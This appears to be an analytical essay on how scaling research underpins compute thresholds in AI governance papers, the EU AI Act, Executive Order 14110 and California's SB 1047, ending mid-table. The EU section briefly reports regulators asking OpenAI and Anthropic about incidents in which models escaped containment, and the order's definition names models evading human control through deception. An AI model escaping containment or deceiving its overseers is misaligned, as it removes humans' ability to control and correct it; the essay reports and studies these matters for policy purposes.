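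Few forecasts are on record from before the results were known. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different type of model of about the same size. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. In 2022, Chinchilla passed a score on MMLU more than a year before forecasters had expected a model to reach it.

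Researchers have mostly used rescoring and fine-tuning to explain jumps that had already happened. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo drew their smooth curves after GPT-3's arithmetic was well known, and Snell and colleagues already had the larger models they used to check their method. Snell and colleagues also made one forecast they could not check, for APPS, a hard set of programming problems on which all of Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They estimated that models in that series would begin to improve at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Howe recorded each prediction before the data existed, but for very small models.

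AI companies now also track abilities by loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss to compare their models and anticipate new abilities. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), Pachocki links fluent conversation to a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal data, effective step-by-step reasoning to about 0.91, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics to losses below 0.8. He matched these abilities to losses after they had appeared. He expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he cannot name them and no tests for them exist.

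None of the forecasting methods would help with those. Snell and colleagues need examples of the task for fine-tuning, PassUntil needs problems to solve, and Howe needs a known mechanism, so each can forecast only an ability that somebody has already thought of.

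## How governance papers turned scaling results into a case for compute triggers

In a small group of papers that began in 2022, some governance researchers treat the smooth fall in loss as evidence that training compute indicates how capable a model is. They also argue that because abilities on single tasks can jump suddenly and are hard to forecast, developers should have duties before anyone has found a dangerous model.

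### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) combines the two findings. It argues that a large model's loss is predictable, and its average performance over many tasks roughly so, but its specific abilities are not. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to forecast for a single day than for a whole season. The Anthropic team that wrote it included Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan, who had written the 2020 scaling papers.

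Ganguli and colleagues took their examples of jumps from arithmetic, exam questions and programming. On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1 percent, while the 13-billion model scored 8 percent and the 175-billion model 80 percent. On MMLU, Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, less than half the full model's score. The success rate of a family of Google models at writing programs rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Answers on all these tests are marked right or wrong, so the later objection about scoring applies to them, though less clearly to MMLU. Ganguli and colleagues had only an impression of how common jumps are, which was that they happened on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

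"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also describes a kind of surprise that doesn't require a sudden jump in performance. A large model accepts any input, so it may have abilities that nobody has tried to use. To demonstrate this, the team asked language models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63 percent at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a program built to score this risk. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's rate of wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend was 2.2 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

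Ganguli and colleagues use the predictability of loss mainly to explain why companies build large models. A company that can calculate the loss in advance has a fair idea of what it will get for its money. But it can't tell what harm the model might do, because specific abilities are unpredictable. The paper recommends searching models for harmful behaviour before release, building better evaluation tools, experimenting with company governance and studying the jumps in ability. It does not propose a compute threshold, and its only proposal about compute is to give academics more of it.

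### From a research finding to a threshold

The next year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added a threshold to the argument. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors, who came from AI companies, universities and research institutes, chose the word "could" deliberately, because much of what they propose applies before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They consider it risky to wait for proof because models spread quickly. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered it only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted it on several public websites.

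A law needs a more precise definition than this, and developers have to be able to tell before training whether it will cover them. An appendix to the paper compares several definitions without settling on one. The simplest would cover every general model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. That was probably more than any model had used by then, and the chips alone would have cost about $100 million or more. Another definition would cover any model likely to be more capable than the best models already shown to be safe. This threshold would change with new evidence, but a regulator would have to judge whether a new algorithm or dataset made up for a smaller training run.

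To support the compute threshold, Anderljung and colleagues write that training compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, citing a second appendix as evidence. The appendix reproduces the 2020 curves for loss and cites a literature review by Pablo Villalobos for the claim that compute also improves many downstream tasks, but qualifies this evidence by calling loss "currently an unreliable predictor" of performance on individual tasks. Compute can still correlate with overall capability if individual tasks are hard to predict, because average performance across tasks is easier to predict. However, the appendix contains no measurements of breadth like those that Ruan and colleagues published in 2024.

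Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, added practical reasons for regulating through compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can refuse access to the chips, inspectors can count the chips, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone can copy them once they are public. These advantages don't depend on the scaling laws, but they would be of little use to a regulator if compute had no link to capability.

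Sastry and colleagues write that AI systems consistently develop more sophisticated capabilities as developers use more compute, and they credit the scaling laws in a footnote with predicting this. Later in the same section they are more careful, and correctly explain that the laws predict performance on the training objective and are not always reliable for individual tasks.

### What the papers cite for each step

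The table lists the main sources that four of the papers give for the technical steps of the argument.

| Paper | More compute lowers loss | Performance on tasks improves | Abilities can appear suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Hestness and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues | The GPT-3 and Gopher papers | Results from GPT-3, Gopher and Google's programming models |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues; Villalobos | Villalobos | Wei and colleagues |
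| Sastry and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues; Villalobos | Owen | Ganguli and colleagues; Wei and colleagues |
| Heim and Koessler | Kaplan and colleagues; Hoffmann and colleagues; Villalobos; Sutton | The GPT-3 and Gopher papers; Ganguli and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |

Most of the evidence on loss comes from two laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind. For task performance, the GPT-3 and Gopher papers each describe one developer's models, so Owen's study of several model families is closer to what a regulator needs. GPT-3's average scores show performance improving smoothly with scale, while its arithmetic scores are a standard example of a sudden jump.

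Hardly any experiments support the further claim that more capable models are more harmful. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models produced more toxic text, but this is a mild harm. Anderljung and colleagues point to a drug-discovery program that researchers set to look for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The example is alarming, but the model was small and specialised, so it is not evidence that danger grows with training compute.

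Later governance papers often cite earlier ones for points that only experiments can settle. Heim and Koessler write that models larger than any yet trained may have dangerous abilities that are hard to predict. They cite Anderljung and colleagues, who took most of their examples of sudden improvement from Wei and colleagues. For the relationship between compute, loss, capability and risk, Heim and Koessler refer readers to Anderljung and colleagues, Sastry and colleagues, and an article then in preparation by Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). That article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, answers the scoring objection by quoting Anderljung and colleagues. LawAI then recommended compute thresholds to a California working group on frontier models, citing Pistillo and colleagues as well as Heim and Koessler in support.

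These policy papers mostly keep the qualifications made in earlier papers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung, even calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk". But the papers in favour of compute thresholds draw on the same few experiments, so counting them overstates the evidence. They also share authors. Anderljung and Schuett worked on both the 2023 paper and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and Koessler worked on two of the 2024 papers.

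### The case for starting early

Put together from these papers, the argument for an early threshold runs as follows.

1. A model trained with more compute than any before it may have an ability that earlier models lacked.
2. Nobody can reliably say in advance what that ability will be or how much compute it will take.
3. Some such abilities would be dangerous.
4. Once a model is public, people can copy it or misuse it before anyone discovers the danger.
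5. Testing a harmless model costs much less than missing a dangerous one.
6. Developers should therefore have to test their models from some amount of compute below the first known dangerous model.

Suppose that a dangerous ability will appear somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with every point in this range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. If the duty to test starts at 10^26, the midpoint of that scale, the ability has a one-half chance of appearing below the threshold, where no testing is required. A threshold of 3.2 × 10^25 reduces that chance to one quarter, and a threshold of 1.6 × 10^25 reduces it to one tenth.

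The lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Suppose 30 models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, testing each one costs $2 million, and the tests always find the ability in time to prevent harm. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 then costs $60 million and removes a 50% chance of missing the ability, so it is worthwhile if a miss would cause more than $120 million of damage. If the law instead required a licence that cost developers $50 million per model, the damage would have to exceed $3 billion. Heim and Koessler therefore advise pairing stricter requirements with higher thresholds.

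The argument favours a low threshold but doesn't establish what it should be. In the invented case, the probability of one half depends entirely on the assumed range. If the ability could appear anywhere from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, the chance that it appears below 10^26 is three quarters. If the range is 10^25 to 10^30, the chance is one fifth. Nobody has good evidence for any of these ranges. Hooker (2024) raises the more basic question of whether risk changes at any particular amount of compute.

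In practice, the papers base their thresholds on existing models. Heim and Koessler put the leading models of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They consider models above that range the most important to cover, because they are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. Covering the leading models themselves could also be justified, since their developers had found possible warning signs. A threshold of 10^24 would be very cautious and would probably cover many harmless models. Pistillo and colleagues likewise see no need yet for a threshold well below the leading models, although they suggest a safety margin because developers can improve a model after pretraining.

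Aviation regulators instead start with an acceptable level of risk and derive rules from it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the American standard that a failure which prevents an aircraft from continuing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The paper proposes that AI companies also begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model could cause harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Anderljung and colleagues did not calculate their example threshold of 10^26 in this way.

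Test results can narrow the range. Suppose developers in the invented case test models up to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and find that none has the ability. The chance that the ability appears below 10^26 then falls from one half to one third. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise in this way as people learn which models are harmless. But the calculation holds only if the tests would have found the ability and methods stay the same. A better algorithm could produce the same ability with less compute, even at levels where the tests found nothing.

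Anderljung and colleagues also suggest avoiding large jumps in compute between models. A standard could limit a new model to a certain multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. If the limit were three times, a dangerous ability would first appear in a model trained with at most three times the compute that ability requires. A developer who went straight from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP could overshoot by a factor of almost 100. Such a limit deals with the uncertainty more directly than a fixed threshold, because nobody has to guess how much compute the ability requires.

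### When predictability and unpredictability are compatible

The case for compute triggers can cite both the scaling laws, because large models are predictable, and the emergence results, because they are not. The two are compatible because the argument requires only that the chance of a dangerous ability rises with compute. In the invented case, nobody knows where the ability will appear, but the chance that a model has it is 25 percent at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 percent at 10^26 and 75 percent at 3.2 × 10^26. A regulator who can test only a few models should therefore begin with the largest.

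Pistillo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tort law, where liability can depend on whether a harm was foreseeable. They suggest that a court might treat a large amount of training compute as one sign that the developer should have foreseen harm, especially given the scaling laws. They also argue that particular capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. This is consistent with the first claim, because a developer may know that a larger model is more likely to be dangerous without knowing what the danger will be. The developer would have a better defence if the harm came from an ability unrelated to the model's size.

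The case for a compute threshold fails for abilities of that kind. The drug-discovery program found its poisonous molecules in under six hours, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little training compute compared with leading language models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological models like these. Few studies have examined how such models scale, and the quality of their data matters more. They also take about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Unpredictable dangers are still a reason to test such models, but compute is a poor way to choose which ones to test. Pistillo and colleagues leave open how the law should deal with risks from models below the threshold.

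The two claims also conflict if a law treats every model below the threshold as safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an initial exemption for models below about 10^26 FLOP could be appropriate, so that small and academic developers know the rules don't apply to them. But if nobody can predict where dangerous abilities will appear, the scaling laws can't rule them out below 10^26 FLOP. Experience supports the exemption better, since no general model at the time appeared to have sufficiently dangerous abilities. That was reasonable evidence about models built with 2023 methods, but it weakens as methods improve.

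The same paper points out another gap in the exemption. Someone could take a published model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute and continue training it until the total exceeds the threshold. The paper suggests some minimal rules for publishing models trained with as little as a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. These rules would partly close the gap, but they would also impose duties on some of the developers the exemption is meant to spare.

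### What changes if the jumps come from scoring

If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right about most of the reported jumps, compute predicts capability better than the jumps suggest. But the case for a wide safety margin is weaker, because a developer using the right measure could predict a dangerous ability before it appeared.

Suppose a forecast predicts that an ability will appear at 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and a regulator accepts a 5 percent chance that it appears below the threshold. If the forecast could be off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, with errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the threshold has to be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it could be off by a factor of only about 1.26, the threshold can be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than six times higher. Better forecasts would therefore exempt many developers from regulation without increasing the risk.

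To benefit from smooth progress, however, a regulator has to know what to measure. Anderljung and colleagues stress that there are often many possible measures, which could lead to different forecasts. Suppose two models are asked for 17 × 24, which is 408. One answers 400, and the other answers 41 because it added the numbers instead of multiplying them. The first answer is much closer, but the second may involve only one wrong step. Distance from the correct answer and number of wrong steps could change differently as models grow, and nobody knows in advance which will better predict when models start to get the answer right.

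Their other reply is that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, a point Snell and colleagues also made later. Heim and Koessler repeat it with the same two examples, car crashes and mathematics problems. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point and cite a 2023 blog post by Jason Wei, the lead author of the emergence paper. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that capabilities will probably continue to "seemingly emerge". They concede a good deal to the objection with the word "seemingly", but a regulator can still be unprepared for an ability that only seems to appear suddenly.

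Abilities can surprise developers even without a sudden jump in performance. Accuracy at predicting who would reoffend rose gradually with model size, but the ability could have gone unnoticed because nobody had asked a model to make such predictions. Users of earlier models discovered after release that the models solved more problems when told to think step by step. Because of discoveries like these, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat a light risk assessment regularly after release, for example every three months. Such discoveries are a strong reason to keep testing but a weaker reason to set any particular compute threshold, because small models can have overlooked abilities too, though Ganguli and colleagues think larger models are harder to characterise.

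Better forecasting could also become one of the duties that a threshold triggers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers run small-scale experiments before a large training run to predict what the finished model can do, and take precautions if the results are worrying. Compute would still determine which developers have to do this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system as Heim and Koessler, in which compute is the first filter. As long as compute ranks models roughly by risk, that system could work whether dangerous abilities appear suddenly or gradually.

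## The reasoning in the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses training compute as a first filter for selecting models for closer attention, much as the governance papers recommend. Its legal test is based on capability, and models above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP are only presumed to meet it.

### Capability as the test, compute as the evidence

The argument begins with two definitions in Article 3, which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines. High-impact capabilities are "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A systemic risk is a risk that is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

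Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers, the Act's term for those who put a model on the EU market under their own name, must evaluate any model in this class, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

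The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives the reason for using compute. It says that, according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, cumulative training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The recital links compute directly to capabilities without mentioning loss or any scaling research, so it combines the first two steps of the scaling argument.

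| Provision | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, high-impact capabilities | Compares a model with the most advanced ones | Regulators can rank models by capability |
| Article 3, systemic risk | Ties the risk to high-impact capabilities | More capable models can do more harm |
| Recital 111 | Treats compute as an approximation of capability | More compute lowers loss, and lower loss improves task performance |
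| Article 51(2) | Presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP | Compute is accurate enough to trigger legal duties |
| Article 51(3) | Tells the Commission to update the threshold | The link between compute and capability changes |
| Annex XIII | Lists other evidence for designating a model | Compute can miss a model that matters |

The Act links capability to harm largely by definition. A model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk without separate evidence that it is dangerous, although its provider can argue that it is an exception. Article 51(2) presumes only that the model has high-impact capabilities, but recital 111 goes further and describes a presumption that it has systemic risks.

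Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is a much higher standard than being one relevant approximation, and compute does not meet it for individual abilities or for risk.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, since later training could push the total over the threshold. In the notice, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

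Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, think providers would typically know that a model will reach the compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run starts. At that point there is no model to test, so the regulator learns little about risk from the notice. They suggest a second, more detailed report after training and a third when the model is final.

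When it submits its notice, a provider may argue that the model is an exception, either because it is not among the most advanced or because it has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards are not a valid argument at this stage, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

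The Commission invites providers to submit benchmark results as evidence about capability, or forecasts of those results, including forecasts "based on scaling analyses". A provider can therefore use scaling research to rebut a presumption that itself relies on scaling research. This makes sense because the provider knows far more about the model than its total training compute. For example, a company that trained a small model far past the compute-optimal point could use its own scaling curves to show that the model would perform well below others trained with the same compute. The Commission also asks for details such as the number of parameters, data handling and training methods, and considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

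Under the Act, the Commission can designate a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Training cost, time or energy use can stand in for a compute figure. Recital 111 also lists the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

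Three of these criteria (parameters, amount of data and compute) are the quantities in the scaling laws, so they are of only limited use in assessing a model that performs unusually well for its compute. Data quality, autonomy and access to tools are more informative about such a model. The number of users measures reach rather than capability. A model of ordinary ability that a hundred million people rely on could have an impact equivalent to that of a more advanced model, whatever its training compute.

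The two corrections are not equally easy to use. A provider has a reason to speak up when compute overstates its model's capability, but may prefer to stay silent when compute understates it. In principle, a model below the threshold that matches the most advanced ones already belongs to the systemic-risk class, and its provider has to comply without waiting for a designation. But in the Commission's reading, only the compute threshold and a related one for modified models currently trigger the duty to notify. The Commission or its panel may therefore have to discover the model themselves.

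After a model is designated as having systemic risk, its provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52(6), in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

### A fixed number for a moving standard

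The capability standard moves because the most advanced models keep changing. The Commission says that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level. A fixed level would have required lawmakers to name the dangerous abilities and decide how to measure them. A relative standard also covers abilities that nobody has thought of yet, but it is hard to apply before training. The fixed number of operations can be applied before training, but it becomes outdated.

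Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that could justify a change, but it does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

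Whether the Commission would raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is meant to follow. Suppose the largest training run uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. Suppose also that for two years the largest run grows fourfold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year. To keep covering the abilities that initially took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the threshold at half the largest run, the Commission would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 144 times the lower figure.

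The definition in Article 3 supports the second approach, because models that only match the leaders of two years ago are no longer among the most advanced. Under this approach, the compute threshold could still miss a model if its developer has a better algorithm than other companies, since that model could match the leaders with far less compute. Lowering the threshold to include it would also bring in many weaker models, so designation is probably the better remedy.

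Erben and colleagues give two more reasons to raise the threshold. Society may adapt to a once-dangerous ability, for example because other AI models help defend against it, and the regulator can assess only so many models. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Their proposal to raise it to 10^26 would fit the Act's definition only if the most advanced models all use more training compute than that. Otherwise, the higher threshold would exclude models that the Act is meant to cover.

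### The origin of 10^25

Neither Article 51 nor recital 111 gives a reason for setting the threshold at 10^25. The threshold was not in the original 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added that chapter during the negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023.

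The Commission briefly explained the threshold in the questions and answers it published after the agreement. It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. Erben and colleagues likewise think lawmakers "likely" chose the number to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

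OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 does not disclose the model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. On that estimate, lawmakers set the threshold just below the leading model of 2023, low enough to also cover a close competitor. They did not derive it from a measured relationship between compute and danger. The threshold is therefore a reasonable marker of the frontier in 2023, but it is not evidence that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 FLOP.

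### What counts towards the total

Under Recital 111, cumulative compute includes the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its rule for the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models is narrower and covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

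| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses or merges | Training a parent model whose outputs a new model learns from |
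| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments, and research that leads to better training methods |

These rules can determine whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a company pretrains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, which takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model then generates 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The company keeps the best trillion tokens and trains the model on them, using another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If only the tokens it kept counted, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24. If the company made the synthetic data public, it would not have to count any of the compute used to generate it, and the total for the same model would be 8.4 × 10^24.

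The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. Excluding research compute has a larger effect on what the total measures. A company might use a great deal of compute to discover a better training method, then use that method to train a strong model just below 10^25 FLOP, and the total would leave out the research that made the model strong. Including research compute would be difficult, because one discovery can improve many models and some experiments lead nowhere.

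Erben and colleagues propose somewhat different rules, which would count computation that updates the parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the computation for choosing moves because the moves were most useful to the version of the program that produced them. Unlike the Commission, they would generally leave out computation used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse.

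Erben and colleagues would also require two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters and tokens, whereas the Commission requires only one. Providers would then use the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. With estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25, the mean is 1.06 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the threshold. Erben and colleagues would be more lenient about minor techniques. Providers could normally leave these out of detailed tracking if the techniques together used less than 20 percent of the total compute.

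According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The rule exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, but it rests on the assumption that small additions of compute make small differences. The small model that improved greatly on GSM8K after fine-tuning with little compute is a counterexample, at least for a single skill.

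### The threshold in December 2026

The threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 51. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold since then.

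The scientific case for the compute threshold has since become weaker. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before deployment, but warn that it correlates less closely with capability as companies rely more on later training and on computation when the model answers. Their study represents their own views, and the Commission has not adopted its proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26. The study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced in October 2025. The others include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities directly and a study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk, either of which could help the Commission add the benchmarks and indicators that Article 51(3) allows.

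Enforcement has changed more than the Act's compute threshold. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026, so there is now a body to issue the alerts that can lead to designation. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, briefed the panel on 23 November about its first enforcement actions. The panel had contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped containment. The office asked both companies about every such breach, whether it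 affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

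## The reasoning in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

Like the AI Act, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines the models of concern by what they can do, then uses training compute to find them. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, adopted the order's figure of 10^26 operations. The definition built around that figure changed several times before the governor vetoed the bill.

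### Dangerous abilities and the reporting trigger

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general model that does well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing them.

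The government wanted to hear from companies before they trained a model, when nobody could yet apply this definition to it. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The word "potential" includes models whose capabilities are not yet known, as "could" does in the definition of frontier AI by Anderljung and colleagues.

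The Secretary was to set the technical conditions for reporting after consulting the foreign policy, defence, energy and intelligence departments. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40 percent of peak, so the government would know about any single site that could train a covered model in a few weeks.

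The trigger and the definition could cover different models. Developers had to report a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but not one trained with 5 × 10^25, even if it could help someone make a weapon. This is tolerable for a reporting duty, because reporting a harmless model takes only some paperwork and the Secretary could change the threshold.

Another clause of the order relied on compute much more heavily. It called for rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented American computing power to train a model that could be used in malicious hacking. Until the Secretary determined which models those were, the definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above, in a single data centre. This used the amount of compute as a proxy for one particular dangerous skill, which is the inference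 that the scaling evidence supports least. The definition also would not have covered a developer who spread the training over several data centres.

Defining the trigger by a model's capabilities instead was not obviously better. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter post critical of compute thresholds, the Commerce Department's proposed rule referred to large models with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity but got no more specific. The post asks how a cloud company is supposed to know a model's potential capabilities before anyone has trained it. This difficulty is one of the better arguments for a compute trigger, because the cloud company can at least count the chips it rents out.

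The order required the Secretary to update the conditions regularly, but did not specify what evidence would justify raising or lowering the compute thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a later order on AI and cybersecurity, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, calls for using classified tests of cyber ability to determine which models it covers.

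### The lower trigger for biological models

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the interim threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. By the 6ND rule, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 2.4 trillion tokens. A hundred H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak could do that training in a month, but they would need 79 years to reach the general threshold of 10^26.

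The order gives no reason for the lower threshold. The most likely reason is that specialised biological models generally take far less compute to train than chatbots, so the general threshold would probably have missed them. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. Designing a dangerous virus is also among the worst things a model could help with, which could justify asking for reports at a lower level of compute.

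The two triggers show that the same amount of compute means different things in different fields. In Europe, 10^23 FLOP only marks a model as general-purpose. The American order required developers who used that amount to train on biological sequences to report security measures and red-team results to the government. The scaling laws provide no way to convert between the two. Loss on DNA and loss on English measure errors in predicting different things, and Henighan and colleagues found very different exponents for language, images and mathematics. A sensible threshold for biology would have to come from tests of what biological models trained with various amounts of compute can do, and the order doesn't refer to any.

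The biological trigger also covered models that the order's definition would probably exclude. For example, the developer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA would have had to report it, even though the model is below the definition's minimum of tens of billions of parameters and may not count as general.

Mixed training data is harder to classify. Suppose a company had trained a model with 10^25 operations, 60 percent of them on ordinary text and 40 percent on biological sequences. The biological part would have taken 4 × 10^24 operations, or 40 times the lower trigger. But because the model was not trained *primarily* on biological data, only the general trigger would have applied, and the model was well below it. A rule that counted only the operations used on biological data would have covered this model, but a regulator would have needed to know the training mix as well as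 the total.

### Three versions of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill addressed harms such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. It placed safety duties on the developers of "covered models", a term whose definition later changed.

| Version | Models covered | What it assumed about compute and capability |
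|---|---|---|
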